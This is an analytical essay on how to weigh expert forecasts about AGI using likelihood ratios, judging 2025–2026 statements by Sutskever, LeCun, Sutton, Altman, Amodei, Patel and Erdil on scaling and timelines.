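Whether an argument is sound doesn't depend on who makes it. Minsky and Papert's dislike of neural network research has no bearing on their XOR proof, which anyone can follow, but readers had no way to check their doubt about extra layers. A reader should judge the argument in a forecast on its merits and apply the likelihood ratio only to the part that rests on the researcher's word. A researcher's commitment to a view still affects which sound arguments they present. If ten considerations bear on a question and five favour each side, a committed researcher can give five good arguments without saying anything false, and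 the reader needs to get the other five from someone else.

Knowledge raises a forecast's likelihood ratio, just as commitment lowers it. This answers specialists who object that discounting them for commitment rewards ignorance, since the people most committed to a field usually know the most about it. Suppose a committed but well-informed specialist would say "needed" with probability 0.95 if an advance is needed and 0.6 if it isn't. Hearing "needed" from that specialist raises a 50 percent estimate to 61 percent. A neutral person who knows nothing, and would say "needed" half the time in either case, leaves it at 50. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts have much the same cognitive biases as novices, and that their judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true. On AI questions in the 2022 forecasting tournament,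 however, subject experts gave the true outcomes more probability than skilled generalists did.

A specialist's advantage depends on the question. Someone who studies continual learning can say with authority that training a network on new material overwrites old knowledge. But whether an LLM could use written notes to do an accountant's job despite this is partly a question about software and accounting, so the specialist's forecast should get weight closer to an informed outsider's.

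### Common errors

The most damaging error is to discount only opponents. Suppose a critic says "needed" and a company head says "not needed", and both are equally committed to their positions. If a reader discounts both, with likelihood ratios of 0.95/0.85 and 0.85/0.95, the two forecasts cancel and the reader stays at 50 percent. A reader who sympathises with the critic may treat the critic as uncommitted and discount only the company head, and so end at 68 percent. A reader with the opposite sympathies ends at 32 percent. After five such pairs of independent speakers, the first of these two readers is at 98 percent and the second at 2 percent, although both have heard the same people.

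People can even do this with two statements by one person. In January 2026, Hassabis said at Davos that AGI was five to ten years away. A few months later, at Stanford, he said it would come around 2030, plus or minus a year. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Marcus sided "100% with the more conservative" of the two. He had a reason beyond the date, since he shares the demanding definition of AGI that Hassabis gave in January. But Hassabis had the same employer both times, so a reader can't treat one forecast as expert testimony and the other as salesmanship. The ranges also overlap at 2031.

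By October Hassabis had moved his forecast to 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He had also acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously, which is a reason to discount the urgency more than the dates. His latest date is a better guide to what he thinks now than an average of all his dates, since he has presumably already taken his earlier reasons into account.

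The other errors below use the same probabilities as before, with a 50 percent start.

| Error | Example | Mistaken result | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting reprints as new evidence | A reader meets one uncommitted expert's "needed" in three articles | 93% | 70% |
| Ignoring how a reporter found the quotation | A reporter asks ten uncommitted experts and prints only one who said "needed" | 70% | 51% |
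| Counting close colleagues separately | Five uncommitted experts from one team say "needed", with a correlation of 0.5 | 99% | 80% |
| Counting an argument twice | A reader checks an expert's whole argument, gives it a ratio of 3, then adds the expert's word | 88% | 75% |
| Treating a biased claim as evidence against itself | A committed critic says "needed", so the reader leans towards "not needed" | Below 50% | 53% |

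The reporter's quotation is very weak evidence because at least one of ten uncommitted experts would almost certainly say an advance is "needed", whether or not one is. The chance is above 99.9 percent if an advance is needed and 97 percent if it isn't. The same reasoning applies to a social media feed that shows a reader mostly one side.

The calculation is also easy to rig. A reader who picks the probabilities after hearing the forecast can choose 0.85 for a speaker they dislike and 0.3 for one they admire, and so get the answer they wanted. Writing down both numbers before reading the forecast helps, as does checking whether they would still seem fair for a speaker equally committed to the other side.

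## Forecasts from 2025 and 2026, weighed one by one

The calculation is harder to apply to real forecasters than to an invented critic, because their records are mixed and their interests could bias them in more than one direction. Since the start of 2025, LeCun, Sutton, Altman, Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, have given their views on whether AGI needs more than scaling. Patel and the forecaster Ege Erdil have argued mainly about dates.

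The table weighs the latest statement from each of the five speakers against the claim that building a system able to do almost any computer work as well as a person requires a method nobody uses yet. Each row starts with a 50 percent chance that the claim is true. The probabilities assigned to the statements are rough judgements based on each speaker's record and commitments, and readers who disagree with one can replace it and recalculate.

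| Speaker | Latest statement | Chance of saying it if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | Scaling will keep helping, but something important will be missing (late 2025) | 0.80 | 0.55 | 59% |
| LeCun | LLMs will not reach human-level intelligence (2026) | 0.97 | 0.90 | 52% |
| Sutton | Systems that learn from experience will supersede LLMs (September 2025) | 0.90 | 0.75 | 55% |
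| Altman | There is probably a much better architecture to find (2026) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 56% |
| Amodei | Compute and data still matter most, as in 2017 (February 2026) | 0.80 | 0.95 | 46% |

### Sutskever's age of research

Sutskever did as much as anyone to establish scaling. He co-wrote the AlexNet paper, co-founded OpenAI and led its research while the company built ever larger models. In an interview with Patel on 25 November 2025, he described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research, 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and 2026 onwards as a return to the age of research, give or take a few years (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025).

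His main reason was that models generalise "dramatically worse than people", as he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He compared an LLM to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but has a worse career than a classmate who practised for 100 hours. He expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in five to 20 years. The Decoder (2025) reports that he has ideas about how to build one but says people in the field can no longer discuss such ideas freely. Listeners therefore can't check the strongest part of his case.

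By then Sutskever ran Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a research company that had raised $3 billion. At its rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would spend that much on compute in about four weeks. A company that can't match its rivals' computing power has good reason to hope that success will depend on ideas.

Sutskever publicly changed his mind about scaling after he co-founded SSI, though he may have done so privately before. When SSI started in June 2024, its founders wrote that their plan would let them "scale in peace". That November, Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. His 2025 interview therefore repeated a position he had held for a year.

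After the interview he added a correction. He wrote that scaling the current approach would keep producing improvements without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing. The prediction of continued improvement is the more informative part, because he heads a company that sells an alternative and gains nothing by making that prediction. That prediction also fits what happened in 2026.

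The table gives him more weight than the other critics of scaling because he saw what scaling did inside OpenAI until 2024. The 0.55 allows for the fact that a founder in his position would often say the same thing even if scaling were enough. No one can score the "ages" because companies did a great deal of research during the age of scaling and have bought far more chips since it ended.

### LeCun's unchanging verdict

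In a talk in Paris in early 2025, LeCun advised researchers who want to build human-level AI not to work on LLMs. That May he told the podcaster Alex Kantrowitz that "just scaling up LLMs" would not produce human-level AI (transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*). He was still at Meta, which was spending heavily on LLMs. By December, when Fortune (2025) quoted the same remark, he had left Meta and was raising money for Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs.

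LeCun has used stronger language now that he has his own company, AMI Labs. According to Brown University (2026), he said in a talk there that the industry was counting on LLMs to reach human-level intelligence, and called this "complete BS". AMI Labs had by then raised over $1 billion. In Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, a 2026 interview, he agreed that LLMs are useful and have a market, but his answer on human-level intelligence was "Absolutely no." Gamble's investment fund has money in AMI Labs, so the interview also publicizes one of the fund's investments.

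LeCun probably believes what he says, because he said it when it went against his employer's interest, but that doesn't make the statement informative. His verdict did not change in the two years before his latest remarks, though AI models won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad and solved ARC puzzles in that time. If he would have said the same thing whatever the models did, hearing it again adds almost nothing, so his row is close to 50 percent.

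At Davos in January 2026, LeCun argued that LLMs have succeeded because "language is easy", while the physical world is hard (Fortune, 2026). Systems can pass the bar exam and write code, but nobody has a household robot or a car that drives itself everywhere. The claim that language is easy is an explanation after the fact, since researchers spent decades treating language as one of the hardest problems in AI. LeCun also has a poor record of predicting what language models can't learn. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots now answer such questions easily.

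The second half of LeCun's forecast can still be tested. If he is right, robots that cope with an unfamiliar kitchen will need a model of the world that LLMs do not acquire from text. A robot that coped with one while run mainly by an LLM would be strong evidence against him. But because he wrote "just scaling up LLMs", he could say that a system combining an LLM with video training, memory or a separate planner does not count against his forecast.

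### Sutton, the supposed convert

Sutton's criticism of LLMs in his September 2025 interview looks like a statement against interest, because he wrote "The Bitter Lesson" and had a reputation to lose by doubting scale. Commentators who favour the breakthrough view can therefore present the interview as a confession by the other side's founder.

But Sutton had never argued for LLMs. His 2019 essay recommends search and learning in general, and he has spent his career on reinforcement learning. Since 2023 he has also worked with Keen Technologies, a start-up founded by the games programmer John Carmack that trains agents in this way. His reputation as an advocate of compute therefore gave him a weak reason to approve of LLMs in the interview, while his life's work gave him a strong reason to find fault with them. An expert in reinforcement learning would probably have said that learning from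 experience will win even if LLMs were on course to do everything, so the table gives a 0.75 chance of hearing this forecast in that case.

Sutton's argument deserves more attention than his reputation. He thinks a system needs to keep learning from what happens to it, as animals do. Patel put this objection to Amodei in February 2026. By Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei found the comparison with people interesting but thought it probably wouldn't matter. On this account, an LLM starts as a blank slate and a human baby does not, so training on vast amounts of text partly stands in for what evolution gave the baby. What the model picks up within one long conversation falls somewhere between a person's short-term and long-term memory.

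Patel asked why, in that case, companies spend so much on training LLMs in advance for particular tasks instead of letting them learn on the job. Mowshowitz answers that training in advance works and learning on the job so far doesn't, and that anything a model learned on the job would be lost when its successor arrived a couple of months later. This describes commercial practice fairly, but it doesn't show that training in advance will be enough for a milestone that requires months of accumulated experience.

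### Altman's two statements

Altman claimed in a January 2025 blog post that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and his 2026 remark about an undiscovered architecture sounds like a reversal. But he had limited the 2025 claim to AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", without saying what that understanding was, and that August he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term". He also predicted in the post that in 2025 the first AI agents might join the workforce and materially change what companies produce. "Might" and "materially" are so loose that almost any outcome would fit the prediction.

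His 2026 remark is weak evidence for the breakthrough view, because most researchers would agree that the transformer is probably not the best possible architecture. Someone who thought it good enough for AGI could easily say the same, hence the 0.40. His date is evidence against the breakthrough view. For students in their second year in 2026 to graduate into a world with AGI, it has to arrive by about 2028. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, so someone who expects AGI in two years is probably not waiting for a new architecture, unless he expects AI systems to find one and engineers to adopt it very quickly.

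The older statement is what one would expect from the head of a company that sells LLMs, so it lowers the odds only slightly, with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.95. Multiplying the two ratios, 1.25 × 0.89, brings the reader's probability to 53 percent. Both statements suit him, because investors who hear that the present method works and that a much better one is coming have two reasons to keep investing. Bytepawn's *What Ilya Sutskever, Satya Nadella, and Sam Altman think about AI progress*, which compares three interviews from late 2025, describes all three men as "shaped by the positions they occupy".

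### Amodei's constant hypothesis

In the February 2026 interview Amodei told Patel that AI had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two, from the level of a clever school pupil to a university student and then to some professional work. He hadn't foreseen that coding would move fastest. He thought AI was "near the end of the exponential", meaning close to the point where models match the best people, and said he was most surprised by how few people had noticed. He gave a 90 percent chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and thought it could well come in a few. One reason for his remaining doubt was that companies train models on tasks with checkable answers, and some important work has none.

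Amodei heads a company whose value depends on the scaling hypothesis being true, though by his account he believed it before the company existed. He deserves credit for holding that view when it was unpopular. But his agreement adds little for a reader who has already studied the record of scaling, which is the evidence that makes the hypothesis look good.

Amodei's timing is more open to question. In April 2025 Patel, Erdil and Erdil's colleague Tamay Besiroglu tried to recall whether Amodei had said in 2023 that AGI was two years away or three, and Patel judged him not "that well calibrated". Amodei's 2023 claim was narrower than they remembered. He said that within two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated person to someone who talked to it for an hour. That forecast came true more or less on time and counts in his favor, though his forecast about code counts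 modestly against him.

Mowshowitz also noticed that Anthropic buys less computing power than its chief executive's optimism would seem to justify. That could be a sign of private doubt, or of caution about growth arriving late. Suppose a company with $10 billion in revenue expects ten times as much next year and orders computing power to match. If growth runs four months late, revenue reaches only $46 billion (10 × 10<sup>8/12</sup>), less than half the plan, and the company may not survive. Someone 90 percent sure of the eventual outcome could still spend cautiously, because how much to buy depends on when it happens.

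### Patel's change of mind

Patel is a podcaster, not a researcher, but his forecasts are unusually well documented. In June 2025 he published an essay arguing that AGI was not "right around the corner", because models can't learn on the job. That summer, on the Limitless Podcast, he gave AGI a 60 percent chance by 2040. If the chance were the same every year, his forecast would imply about a 28 percent chance by the end of 2030.

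In an essay reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel called himself "moderately bearish" about the short term. AI companies were paying for thousands of practice tasks to teach models skills such as using a spreadsheet. He argued that nobody would need those tasks if models were about to learn as people do, so this spending suggested that human-like learning was not close.

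Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away, but by October he had shortened his forecast. In an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026), he said that systems matching people in every cognitive domain were a couple of years away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), published on 13 November, he expected AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and possibly within months. He also expected AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027.

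The speed of AI's progress in mathematics was a large part of the reason. In 2024 models struggled with school competitions, and in 2026 one model solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research resembles the part of mathematics that AI does best, because a company can check whether a new training recipe works. Unlike mathematicians, who want to understand why a theorem holds, AI companies mostly want a better model, and deep learning "has not required much new theory anyway". He also thinks that many useful ideas already exist but haven't been connected. He cites Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher who believes people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, since attention was already known.

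Patel quotes an objection from Toby Ord, who finds very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Hassabis made a similar distinction at Davos in January, saying that coming up with breakthrough conjectures is much harder than solving existing ones. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. The reply works if the next advance is a combination of known parts, as the transformer largely was. It is weaker if recognising an advance takes a very large experiment, as it might have with the transformer.

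He also cites evidence of a speed-up inside the companies, including METR's report on Anthropic. At OpenAI, the researchers who used AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. The OpenAI figure measures usage, so we can't tell from it how much faster they worked.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, published on 24 November 2026, Patel answered a reader who saw nothing like this at work. He still believes that models lack basic learning abilities and that it is "totally wrong" to expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all office work. But he changed his mind about which abilities AI research requires. If much of that research can be checked, AI that can't learn on the job could still do it, and the successors it builds might then gain that ability.

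Patel is an early investor in Mechanize, a start-up founded by Erdil and Besiroglu that builds training tasks for AI agents and aims eventually to automate all work. *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026) reported that Google was in talks about a deal with Mechanize worth more than $1.5 billion. *Google negocia un acuerdo de USD 1.500 millones con Mechanize* (Infobae, 2026) puts the company's previous valuation at $500 million. Patel's December essay was awkward for this investment because it described the market for practice tasks as doomed if AGI was near. His November essay suits it better because it gives checkable tasks a central part in getting to superintelligence. Bold forecasts also attract an audience, which gives him another incentive to make them.

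Patel's November view bears on a different claim, that AI will match the best experts in every field by the end of 2030. Suppose he had a 50 percent chance of announcing that view if the claim is true and a 25 percent chance if it is false. A reader who thought the claim 50 percent likely would then think it 67 percent likely. His view shifts a reader's estimate more than LeCun's or Amodei's can, because he had published arguments for the opposite conclusion for eighteen months.

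One piece of his evidence should count for much less. Patel told Cowen that someone at Anthropic expected AI to beat humans at AI research within nine months and had inside information they couldn't share. Patel talks to many people at these companies, and he would probably have met at least one who said this whether or not it was true. The prediction does at least have a date, July 2027.

### Erdil's later date

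Erdil's forecasts surprise people because he bases them on compute but still predicts a late date. He worked at Epoch AI before co-founding Mechanize. In April 2025 he told Patel that around 2045 AI would be able to do "literally everything" a remote worker does. Besiroglu expected this about five years sooner.

By their count, training compute had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) over the previous ten years or so, and AI had gained a major new ability about once for every three of them, first playing complex games, then fluent language, then reasoning and code. Besiroglu listed others that might be needed, such as staying coherent over long tasks, acting independently, and understanding sight and sound as fully as people do. But he thought that only three or four orders of magnitude remained before data centres and chip factories would absorb a sizeable fraction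 of the world's output. At the old rate, that would bring one more major ability, and the rest would have to come while compute grew much more slowly.

The count is crude, because someone else could divide the same decade into two major abilities or six. It also counts compute and new ideas together. In Besiroglu's account, a team that tried to build a reasoning model in 2015 would have lacked the chips, the text and dozens of smaller inventions that came with each increase in scale. Erdil added that much progress in methods comes from running more and larger experiments, so automating researchers would speed up progress less than people think. On this view compute is the main driver and AGI is still far off. People can therefore favor scaling without expecting AGI soon, and those who think a breakthrough is needed don't have to expect it late.

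One of Erdil's supporting claims has failed. He said in 2025 that reasoning models knew more than any person but had never combined ideas from different fields in an interesting way, not even in a small way fit for a popular maths column. The proofs of 2026 contain many such connections. On an Epoch AI podcast he had already admitted that some of his predictions were too conservative, notably about mathematics. His narrower point, that no model had invented a concept that mathematicians found interesting, is close to Ord's and harder to settle.

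By the time Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* was published on 27 November 2026, Erdil was a researcher at Google DeepMind and his median date for full automation was 2040. He gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that a "software-only singularity" would begin within about three years. In this scenario, AI systems improve AI so quickly on a fixed stock of chips that, for example, ten years of progress takes six months. Kokotajlo, his opponent in the debate, put the chance above 50 percent.

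Erdil also expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. In 2025 he said general models were very far from playing an unfamiliar new game. Besiroglu said then that if a model finished one, it would be a "substantial update" towards the view that no major ability was missing.

Someone who confidently expects such evidence should already have adjusted their forecast for it. Suppose Erdil gave a 30 percent chance to full automation by 2035 and an 80 percent chance to AI passing the games test in 2027. Even if failing the test would reduce the 30 percent to zero, passing it could raise it only to 37.5 percent (0.30 / 0.80), because the two results, weighted by their probabilities, must average 30 percent. Either games now impress him less, or the adjustment is already part of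 his move from 2045 to 2040. That move may also be larger than five years, because "full automation" appears to include physical work, whereas the 2045 date was for remote work only.

His professional commitments don't favour a late date. Telling investors to wait twenty years makes it harder for a founder to raise money, although Mechanize did benefit from the idea that models need a great many practice tasks. At Google DeepMind, his forecast is more than ten years later than that of Hassabis, the company's head. The reason to discount his forecast is that he has long been known for giving later dates than most of his colleagues. If he would have kept to a late date with probability 0.85 if expert-level AI doesn't arrive by 2030, and 0.65 if it does, his statement lowers a reader's probability that it arrives by 2030 from 50 percent to 43 percent.

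### Statements that were likely anyway

LeCun's and Amodei's latest remarks were the most predictable, so they should change a reader's view the least. If LeCun said that a scaled-up LLM would be enough, or Amodei said that Anthropic had hit a limit that needed a new kind of system, that should change a reader's view more than everything either has said since 2022.

Patel's change of mind was the least predictable, but others changed their minds too. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz describes many people, including the AI Futures Project, shortening their forecasts at once after METR's report on Anthropic. He thinks most of them were making an update they should have made months earlier, and that some are now overreacting. In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) had written in September that the competitive culture of the leading laboratories and of San Francisco amplifies any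 concern about AI. He recalls that the dangers people debated in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive when forecast. Lambert develops open models, so he has reason to resist alarm that could lead to restrictions on them, but his point about shared culture holds whatever his motive.

Patel and the AI Futures Project are also directly connected. He thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for working with him on significant parts of the November essay. A reader who has already taken account of the METR report and the project's new dates should therefore give Patel a likelihood ratio nearer 1.3 than 2. If the reader starts again from 50 percent, Patel's forecast and Erdil's then cancel almost exactly (1.3 × 0.65/0.85 = 0.99). At the full ratio of 2, the reader would end at 60 percent.

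Much of the other testimony also comes from Patel's interviews, including the statements by Sutskever, Sutton, Amodei and Erdil weighed here. Patel chose the guests and the questions. Mowshowitz calls him "remarkably obsessed with continual learning", and Patel raised the subject with most of them. If these four experts treat learning on the job as the central issue, that may be partly because Patel kept asking about it.

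### Disputes about words and disputes about the world

None of the seven says that AI needs a mathematical account of why learning works. When they say something is missing, they mean an architecture, a training method or an ability. Some of their disagreements shrink if we replace "AGI" with the milestone each person has in mind.

| Pair | What both could accept | What they would still dispute |
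|---|---|---|
| LeCun and Amodei | LLM-based systems may match experts at computer work while robots still lag | Whether such systems understand enough to work unsupervised for months |
| Sutskever and Altman | Scaling keeps helping, and a better method exists | Whether AGI has to wait for that method |
| Sutton and Amodei | General methods that use more compute beat hand-built knowledge | Whether a system must keep learning from its own experience |
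| Patel and Erdil | AI speeds up AI research, and today's models lack some human abilities | How far the speed-up can go without many more chips |

LeCun and Amodei come closest to forecasting different abilities. LeCun's examples of human-level ability are household robots and cars, and he thinks LLMs lack even a cat's grasp of the physical world. Amodei describes AI geniuses working in a data centre. If AI could design drugs and prove theorems but not clear a table, both men could say they had been right.

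Patel and Erdil use different milestones too, but they would still disagree if they used the same one. Erdil's singularity would multiply the pace of progress about 20-fold, and METR found roughly a doubling at Anthropic. Patel expects today's doubling to grow into something like the 20-fold pace within a few years, while Erdil expects a shortage of chips and data to prevent that. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, sceptics quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, give an economic reason for siding with Erdil. They find that although AI progress has sped up, each further step has required more research spending than the last, and they conclude that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.
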